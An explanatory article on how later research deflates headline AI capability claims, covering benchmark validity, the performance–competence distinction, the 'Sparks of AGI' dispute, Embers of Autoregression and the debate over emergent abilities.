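# Deflationary Follow-ups to Headline AI Capability Claims

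## What a capability claim asserts and how later work tests it

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do a given kind of task at a given level, such as passing a professional exam, writing working software, or solving an open problem in mathematics. Companies make such claims when they release a new system, and academic researchers do when they publish test results. Other researchers then re-examine the more striking claims by rerunning the test with different questions or a different scoring rule, or by asking which people the system supposedly beat. Often they conclude that the claim was too strong or rested on a flaw in the test, and such work is called a deflationary follow-up. Some follow-ups draw counter-replies arguing that the correction was itself mistaken or overstated.

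Readers of these exchanges need to separate three questions: whether the original claim had good support, whether the correction was sound, and what AI systems can do now. The answer to one often provides little evidence about the others. For example, a correction can be entirely right about a claim from 2023 but provide very little evidence about the systems of 2026.

### The vocabulary of testing

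Most of the systems in dispute are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of human-written text to predict the next word. They answer a question by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. After this initial training, developers train the models further to make them useful, and they train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before answering. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from the product built around it: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

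A prompt is the text a tester gives the model, including the question and any instructions or worked examples. A harness is the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and limits during a test. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds. An evaluation harness assigns the tasks and grades the results. An agent harness lets the model plan, call tools and act on what the tools return, so a test of an "agent" always tests a model and a harness together. Elicitation is everything a tester does with prompts, settings, tools and effort to get a model's best performance.

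A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare systems, with a scoring rule, or metric, that turns a system's outputs into a number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that a benchmark is also a convention, since a community of researchers typically chooses it as a shared yardstick. The choice of metric can greatly change the same system's score. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so testers often set the same task several times. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts and gets three tries. Assuming the attempts are independent, the system scores about 42% if the metric requires success on all three and about 98% if one success is enough.

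### The parts of a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The claim is what researchers conclude about mathematical reasoning from the score. How well the score supports that conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence on construct validity.

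A public claim needs a slightly finer division, because it usually ranks a named product against people and reaches readers who never see the test. Suppose a company announces, "Model X scores 85% on 200 exam questions, better than most people." The company is making claims about six things: the system, the tasks, the conditions, the scoring, the comparison group and the wording. A critic can dispute any one of these without disputing the other five.

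"Model X" may refer to a whole family, with a large version, a cheap version and a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off. The company may have tested an internal version that nobody outside can use. Academic papers are often no clearer. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that test language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they examined, 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning setting was on. Among all the full-text papers, 18.4% gave the date of the test. A second team that fails to reproduce the 85% may therefore have tested a different version or setting.

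The 200 questions are a sample of those the exam might have contained. If the company drew them at random, the score still depends partly on which questions it happened to draw. Model X got 170 right, or 85%, so the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 80% to 90%. A rival that scored 88% has not clearly beaten it. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

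Test designers also rarely draw questions at random. They often take whatever is at hand, and those questions can be unrepresentative in ways that raise a model's score. One example in the review is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance with larger numbers. Worse, the questions or their answers may have been in the model's training data. This contamination can make the test measure recall instead of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers currently neither track nor disclose it.

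A result also depends on the test conditions, such as whether Model X got one attempt or ten, and whether it could run a calculator program, search the web or see worked examples first. Even small omissions in the instructions can decide the outcome. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, which found that a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grading program looks in one particular place, so a system could write a good script and still fail.

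Scoring can also introduce errors. Exact matching, which 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used at least in part, can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. The stored answers may also be wrong. Ten bad entries in a key of 200 could move Model X's score by five points in either direction, as much as the margin of chance error. Even a rule chosen deliberately can fail a good answer. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers expected. That is a company's account of its own product, but fixed answer keys in general have this problem.

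Whether a model is "better than most people" depends on which people it is compared with. A score of 85% on an exam would rank differently against randomly chosen adults, students who have revised for it, and practitioners who passed it years ago. In a 2022 *Author Correction* to their guide to testing humans alongside machines, Cowley, Natter and colleagues complain that studies may leave out how many people took part or how expert they were. Comparisons can also be unfair to the machine. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability.

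Finally, a claim's wording can overstate the result even if every number holds up. "Scores 85% on exam questions" is a much weaker claim than "understands the law", but the stronger one makes the headline. The most common overstatement of this kind is a class-level claim, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general from tests of particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contain one (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

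Critics of AI are no less prone to dropping qualifiers than its promoters. The two researchers imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning setting, tools or web search. Its abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The study may have reported its results accurately, but neither statement mentions which model was tested or how, which a doctor would need to know to interpret the results.

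### Performance and competence

Most of these challenges rely on a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system did in a test, and competence, which is what it is able to do. Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction into linguistics in 1965 to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" has usually slipped despite knowing the right form of the verb, whereas someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence of Mandarin because they don't know the language.

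Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should adopt the methods that psychologists developed for infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it is supported. This suggests that they do expect objects to fall, and that poor control of their hands hides this knowledge. Testing an ability in a way that avoids a physical limitation can also confirm that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it much safer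 to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word "knows", which invites objections when applied to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other, as when a student succeeds by cheating or a competent student panics and fails.

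Model X would resemble the cheat if it had seen the exam paper in training. A model could also give correct sums by looking them up in a giant table of stored additions, but it would have no answer for any sum outside the table. Real competence extends to new cases, so the natural check is to present some. Many deflationary follow-ups do this by changing something that should make no difference to a competent system and seeing whether the score holds.

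Failures are harder to interpret, because many things other than missing ability can cause them. Some tests add a demand unrelated to the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank that compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. One is to show the model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is the better English sentence. The other is to check which sentence the model rates as more probable. The probability check often gave better results, across models of different sizes. A model can evidently track grammar and still do badly when asked to judge it.

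Other failures come from too little computation. A sentence-completion test describes someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to buy larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model that can run a variable number of internal steps on a problem chose "jars" after a few steps. When its designers increased only the number of steps, it chose "glow sticks", the right answer.

Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that humans beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out a year later that the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human experiments.

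A failed test therefore shows only that the ability did not appear in this system with these prompts, tools and limits. A single wrong answer shows even less, since a random slip or an ambiguous question could explain it. When a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic advises testers to suspect a problem with the task before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

Failures become stronger evidence of a missing capability as testers rule out other explanations, as happened with Nim. Firestone cites a machine case in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People find the task trivial, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the experimenters had ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause. The result was good evidence of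 a real limit in those networks, but it did not by itself show that AI in general cannot do the task.

Some linguists reject the distinction for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so that when the model fails "it is their competence that is at fault". The objection has some force, because "ideal conditions" have no obvious limit and an enthusiast can always blame the prompt. But anyone who offers that excuse can test it by naming the condition that supposedly hid the ability, changing it and running the test again, as Lampinen did. The excuse deserves little credit if nobody has tested it this way.

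### Claim, follow-up, reply and newer models

A dispute about analogies shows how the exchange usually goes. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or surpassed the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including letter-string puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" In 2024 Lewis and Mitchell set similar puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied the same year that the shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did unreliably without a program to help them.

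Both sides agreed that scores dropped, but they disagreed about whether counting is part of the ability being tested or only an obstacle to showing it. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards the reply, though they concede that people who solve these puzzles must also keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet. On this evidence, the follow-up showed that the original result did not carry over to an altered puzzle without tools. To support its broader conclusion that the models had no general competence in analogy, it needed a further experiment that removed counting as an obstacle.

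The models in such an argument are usually out of date by the time it ends. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, complains that the models in a typical results table will probably be obsolete before anyone reads it. He still sees value in testing several models, because a problem they all share may be more than a quirk of one product. If a newer model solved the shuffled puzzles, that would show what AI systems can do now, but not that the 2023 claim had enough support when Webb and colleagues made it, or that Lewis and Mitchell misread the models they tested.

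The table below lists the main cases by the year of the original claim. One of them, on nested sentences, began with a finding that models failed.

| Year | Claim | What later work changed or contested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Larger language models gain abilities that the scores of smaller ones did not predict | The metric |
| 2022 | People outperform language models on nested sentences | The test conditions |
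| 2023 | An early version of GPT-4 shows "sparks" of artificial general intelligence | The word "intelligence", and outsiders' access to the evidence |
| 2023 | GPT-4 outscores most people on the US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers | The comparison group |
| 2023 | Language models pass tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe | The test items |
| 2023 | Language models match or surpass the average person at analogies | The test items |

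## Claims outsiders cannot check: "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 other Microsoft researchers posted a 155-page paper titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. It described an early version of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released that month. They concluded in the abstract that the system could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for a machine that can do whatever mental work a person can.

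Outsiders could not check the results in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" by rerunning the tests, as they usually can with exam scores, because the Microsoft team had tested a version of the model that was unavailable to them. The team had also invented most of the tasks itself, without a rule for scoring them.

### How the team tested GPT-4

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" uses a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists published in 1994. They described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

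GPT-4 had learned from an enormous and undisclosed body of text, so the researchers tried to think of requests that nobody would have posted online. According to a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, they asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers and a letter in which Mahatma Gandhi supports an electron's candidacy for US president. They then read and judged the answers. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges in its introduction that this approach is subjective and informal and may not meet rigorous scientific standards.

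The paper also openly reports GPT-4's failures, and one section covers those the team traced to next-word prediction. Bubeck described his favourite on the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). The task is to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, so that the total becomes, for example, 615. A person would try a few changes and find that 21 has to become 22. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random, then made further mistakes to justify its choice. It also invented facts, such as the wrong location for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

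Bubeck named two larger gaps. GPT-4 remembered nothing between sessions, and users could not easily teach it new concepts. For those reasons he accepted the label "lowercase" AGI. The 1994 definition includes both planning and learning from experience, so GPT-4 fell short of the team's own standard, and the word "incomplete" was a substantial concession.

### The unicorn and the eggs

Bubeck asked a text-only version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. The code it wrote drew an oval body, four rectangles for legs, a mane, and a small yellow triangle on the head for a horn, according to *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme This American Life. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, but his colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised one. The team then deleted the horn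 from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn, which it put on the head.

This repair is better evidence than the original drawing. It is an early example of a perturbed item, a test question changed slightly so that a memorised answer no longer fits, but it is only one repair of one animal. A repeatable test would need a model version that stays available, a fixed prompt and fixed settings. Testers could ask for drawings of 100 objects, including odd ones such as a teapot with antlers, and keep every drawing. Judges who did not know the requests would then pick a label for each drawing from a list. To test repairs, the testers would remove a part from each of 100 drawings, mark beforehand the region where it belongs, and use a program to count how often the model puts the new part there. They would also have to remove any labels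 from the code, since a line marked "head" would reveal where the part belongs.

In the other demonstration, the team asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, the older system, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, which would stand on the bottle cap with its point upwards. Bubeck told the radio programme that this was "absolutely the right answer".

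GPT-4's stacking answer is much better than ChatGPT's, but it has a visible flaw. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes GPT-4's explanation that the nail's "sharp tip will prevent it from rolling or sliding off the bottle". The tip points at the ceiling, so it does nothing to hold the nail in place. It is also not obvious that loose eggs on a flat book would stay put under a laptop. A proper test would use many randomly drawn sets of objects and define "stable" in advance, perhaps as standing for ten seconds. Someone would then build each answer or run it in a physics simulator. People would need to attempt the same sets, because some may have no stable arrangement. The explanations would need a separate score, since a system can describe a sound stack and give a bad reason for it.

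### The objections

The most serious problem was that outsiders could not use the version of GPT-4 that the team had tested. The team had worked with it before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. An outsider who got a bad unicorn from public GPT-4 had therefore shown nothing about the paper. In a post carried by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, extended the complaint to the training data. Without the data, he argued, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 was handling new cases or recalling old ones. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had also told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training material, so even a new question might be useless after it had been asked once. Searching the internet for unicorns,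 as Bubeck could, is a weak substitute for searching the training data.

These points are correct, and they would be just as correct if GPT-4 had been far more capable than the paper claimed.

A reader also cannot get a success rate from a collection of examples. Suppose a system can solve only one stacking puzzle in five. If researchers try ten such puzzles, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and that success may be the one people remember. Some of the Microsoft researchers met every Friday to share their latest experiences with GPT-4, which is a good way to find surprising behaviour but not to measure how common it is. There is no sign that they hid failures, and Kamar herself said that the behaviours were "not always consistent".

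Marcus also asked whether a calculator or Siri, Apple's voice assistant, might count as an early yet incomplete version of AGI. He was a little unfair, since he wrote that the paper claimed GPT-4 "was" such a version, when it said GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as" one. His objection still holds, because the paper set no threshold that a system could fail to reach. In the podcast, Bubeck described general intelligence as the ability to discuss and reason about any topic, use tools, and interact with people and an environment, which is a much lower standard than matching the human brain at everything.

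Later arguments about AGI have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. By Bubeck's lowercase meaning, AGI had arguably arrived two years earlier, so the respondents presumably had a more demanding definition in mind. The survey is evidence of expert opinion about AGI under that unstated definition, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 fitted the 2023 description.

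Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". The linguist Emily Bender, on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, spoke of a "fan fiction novella" from Microsoft. An employer's investment is a good reason to want independent confirmation, but it does not show that any result is wrong. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, and Ronen Eldan, a mathematician on the team, both say they began as sceptics. Their change of mind slightly eases the concern about motive, but outsiders still could not repeat the work.

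### The team's defence

Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour. They chose "Sparks of AGI" hoping the phrase would excite other scientists. They explained the title candidly, but in doing so they conceded some of Sap's point.

Bubeck gave a more substantial defence of the method in the podcast. He argued that existing benchmarks were no longer informative because GPT-4 might have been trained on all of them. It could even reproduce the hidden code that Google had placed in its BIG-bench test suite to detect such exposure. He said that other tests were too easy, and that tests written for people take human abilities for granted. For example, GPT-4 outscored every human user on a site's mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, but Bubeck thought a headline saying that Amazon could hire it would be misleading, because no interviewer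 checks whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. He added that creative tasks such as writing a film review have no single right answer to score against.

These are all good reasons to write new questions, and the last explains why some of them are hard to mark, but none is a reason to ask each question only once or to leave out the success rate. Bubeck still holds that benchmarks cannot settle the matter. In a March 2025 debate with Bender (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025), he argued that one can judge a system's understanding only by interacting with it and probing how deep that understanding goes. Bender replied that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody should hide the data needed to check it. Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, ended by calling language models both parrot and spark and describing understanding as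 a continuum.

### "Embers of Autoregression"

McCoy, Yao and colleagues, a group mostly at Princeton University, showed in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that one could test GPT-4 on unfamiliar tasks and still quantify the results. "Autoregression" means predicting each next word from the words before it. The group reasoned that a system trained this way on internet text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. They also predicted higher scores on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity.

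One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx", and decoding moves each letter back 12 places. The group encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it perfectly when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, its output was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The method is the same in both cases, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. The wrong answer is also fluent English, as one would expect from a system that favours likely sentences.

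The peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covered five models and 11 tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The group published its test items and the models' responses, and named the exact version of GPT-4, so others could dispute the result in detail.

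McCoy and his co-workers did not refute the Microsoft paper. They tested the public version of the model, and the Microsoft team had already reported planning failures that it blamed on next-word prediction. They also selected in the opposite direction, choosing tasks on which they expected models to struggle, though they explained this openly. They claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly did not claim that models cannot do them. Simple prompts were therefore enough, as long as both conditions got the same ones. A person who has learned to count letters back 12 places can decode a message whether or not it is plausible, so the results do undermine any inference from a brilliant answer to general competence.

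In October 2024 the same researchers repeated part of the work on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and its worst result was nearly as good as GPT-4's best. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The model formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, though it produced far more hidden reasoning for the second kind. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by starting every word with "i", the model did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, a weakness that the original items were too easy to reveal.

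Marcus later argued, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, that the core problems of language models are inherent to the technology. The o1 result fits that view, because the pattern persisted, but it also fits the view that better training gradually makes the pattern unimportant. The model dates from September 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

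### What the paper supported, and what came later

Nobody in this dispute accused the Microsoft team of making up GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 clearly did better than ChatGPT on the stacking puzzle. The horn repair also supports the modest claim that GPT-4 could sometimes do more than copy. The paper did not establish how often it could do so, or how much of the rest was recall. Its statement that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence" had no clear meaning without a threshold, and on the 1994 definition it was at best partly true. Bubeck went further in the podcast, calling GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" and saying he could not distinguish its grasp of other people's thoughts from an adult's. Mock interviews and conversations were far too little evidence for either claim.

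Bubeck's list of things GPT-4 could not do included a digit puzzle that requires trying out alternatives before answering, which reasoning models can now do. In 2023 he also said that proving theorems beyond human reach would be a demonstration with "no ambiguity". In the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), he and McCoy discussed whether current methods of scaling up models could produce new proof techniques for major open conjectures. By 2026 mathematicians were arguing over which of many machine-written proofs were new and correct. These later abilities suggest that Bubeck was right about the direction of progress, but they cannot replace the missing success rates for a model that outsiders never had access to.

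Later benchmark results have not settled whether the term "AGI" applies to current models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the organisers' standard conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

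## Changing the metric: emergent abilities

Researchers who reported emergent abilities had rules for scoring answers, unlike the Microsoft team that studied GPT-4. In 2023, critics argued that those rules had created the effect.

Developers scale up language models by adding parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and by using more text and computing power. As models grow, their loss falls. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Loss follows simple formulas, known as scaling laws, closely enough that developers can forecast a large model's loss before training it.

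### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and they could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

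GPT-3 did no better than chance on another test, Word in Context, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying a different one. But Google later beat chance by scaling up the same general design to 540 billion parameters in PaLM.

Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability requires a model of a particular size. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA more than twice as large did not, perhaps because Google had trained PaLM on better data.

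A few months earlier, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) had explained why such jumps would matter for safety. It pointed out that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The loss can still fall smoothly, because it averages over every kind of text and any one task is a tiny part of the total. The paper compared this to the weather, which varies much more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

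A harmful ability could appear as suddenly as a harmless one like addition. A company could test its small models, find nothing dangerous, and then train a large one with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University proposed instead that models improve gradually and that the researcher's metric makes the improvement look like a jump.

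Their argument starts from tokens, the short pieces of text, such as a word or a few digits, that make up a model's answer. Suppose the average loss per token falls with the number of parameters N according to a scaling law, (N/c)^a, where c is a positive constant and a is negative. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. The chance of getting a single token right is therefore

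p = exp(−(N/c)^a)

and it climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the expected accuracy is about p^L. Edit distance instead counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct the answer. If we ignore additions and deletions, the expected number of errors is about L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two metrics give the following results.

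| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact-match accuracy (p⁵) | Expected errors, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Going from the first row to the second removes one error on average, as does going from the second to the third. But the first step adds 14 percentage points to accuracy and the second adds 42. Someone who saw only the accuracy column might think the model had suddenly learned something between 0.70 and 0.90.

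Reversing the same arithmetic gives an estimate of per-digit accuracy for the GPT-3 results. If every answer has four digits and each digit is equally hard, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of individual digits right. That is still a large improvement, but it starts from about 32% instead of 1%.

A small test makes the jump look sharper. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right 30% of the time, three times the rate of random guessing. Its exact-match accuracy is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. On a test of 100 problems, it has a 78% chance of getting none right and so appearing unable to add. On 10,000 problems, it would get about 24 right, while random guessing would probably get none.

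Gaps between model sizes can also make improvement look sudden. The largest GPT-3 model that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so even a fairly gradual rise could fall entirely between two points on the graph.

The derivation is only approximate because it assumes the chances are independent, and according to a footnote they are not really. When adding numbers, for example, a forgotten carry can affect more than one digit. The exact shape of the curve depends on this assumption, but a rule that requires every part to be right will hide early progress either way.

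Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2022. They warned that exact matching might hide gradual gains, and found that on six tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right.

### Three tests of the explanation

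Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers by accuracy and by edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew, while edit distance improved smoothly. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy. Accuracy also fell with answer length L roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting each token right. The comparison of the two metrics is their best evidence, because only the scoring changed.

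The second test covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Over 92% of the cases of emergence that Jason Wei, the lead researcher on the 2022 paper, had picked out by hand were measured with one of two metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the model rates the correct option as most probable and zero otherwise.

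The 92% figure is less decisive than it sounds without a base rate. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most claimed abilities would fall under them whatever the cause. BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, however, and the others mostly showed no jump, which partly answers this objection. Some later researchers have also misread the figure as meaning that the remaining 8% are truly emergent, but those cases used other metrics, which may distort scores too.

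For a more direct check, the Stanford group rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gave each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better, and a model can improve its score by moving probability towards the correct answer, even before that answer becomes its first choice.

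In the third test, the researchers deliberately created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One type of network compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. When the researchers instead counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed threshold, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The researchers got a similar result by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language task.

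"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that chance may have produced some claims of emergence. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 metrics and 10 model families gives some 88,000 combinations to search for a jump in performance, and a few will look dramatic by luck. The paper puts the total at about a million, which is a multiplication error.

The case is weakest for multiple-choice questions. The p^L formula does not apply to them, so the argument relies on the all-or-nothing grade for each question. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 49% to 51% on a two-option question, its grade goes from 0 to 1. But a test score averages over hundreds of questions, and if different questions switch from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average should rise gradually. A sharp jump in the average requires many questions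 to switch at about the same size, and the grading rule alone does not explain why they would.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei answered the critics on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some tasks look smooth under a gentler metric but denied that all do. In one task, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss changes abruptly at a certain model size. On some other tasks, scores get worse as models grow and then rise sharply. The p^L formula cannot account for that, because if p only rises, so does p^L.

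Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, posed a more systematic challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared the models' test scores with their loss instead of their size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less, and models with the same loss scored about the same. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics word problems, each in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

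The group repeated the analysis for the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The probability that models gave to the correct answer started to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but as Du and colleagues explained, a smooth Brier curve can reflect a model becoming less overconfident before it learns any answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns to put 25% on every option, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing. Falling overconfidence may also explain some of LaMDA's smooth curves, but nobody can tell without checking its probabilities.

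These results weaken the claim that the choice of metric fully explains emergence, but they do not restore the original picture of a sudden leap. The curve bends at the threshold, and scores then climb gradually. The group did not try continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, so exact matching could still explain the pattern there. The 2.2 threshold also cannot be applied to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

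In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard University found that jumps can also come from the random seed, a number that fixes a model's starting point and the order of its training data. Because training is expensive, studies of scaling usually train one model at each size. This group trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successes rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could easily get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and would report a sudden new ability.

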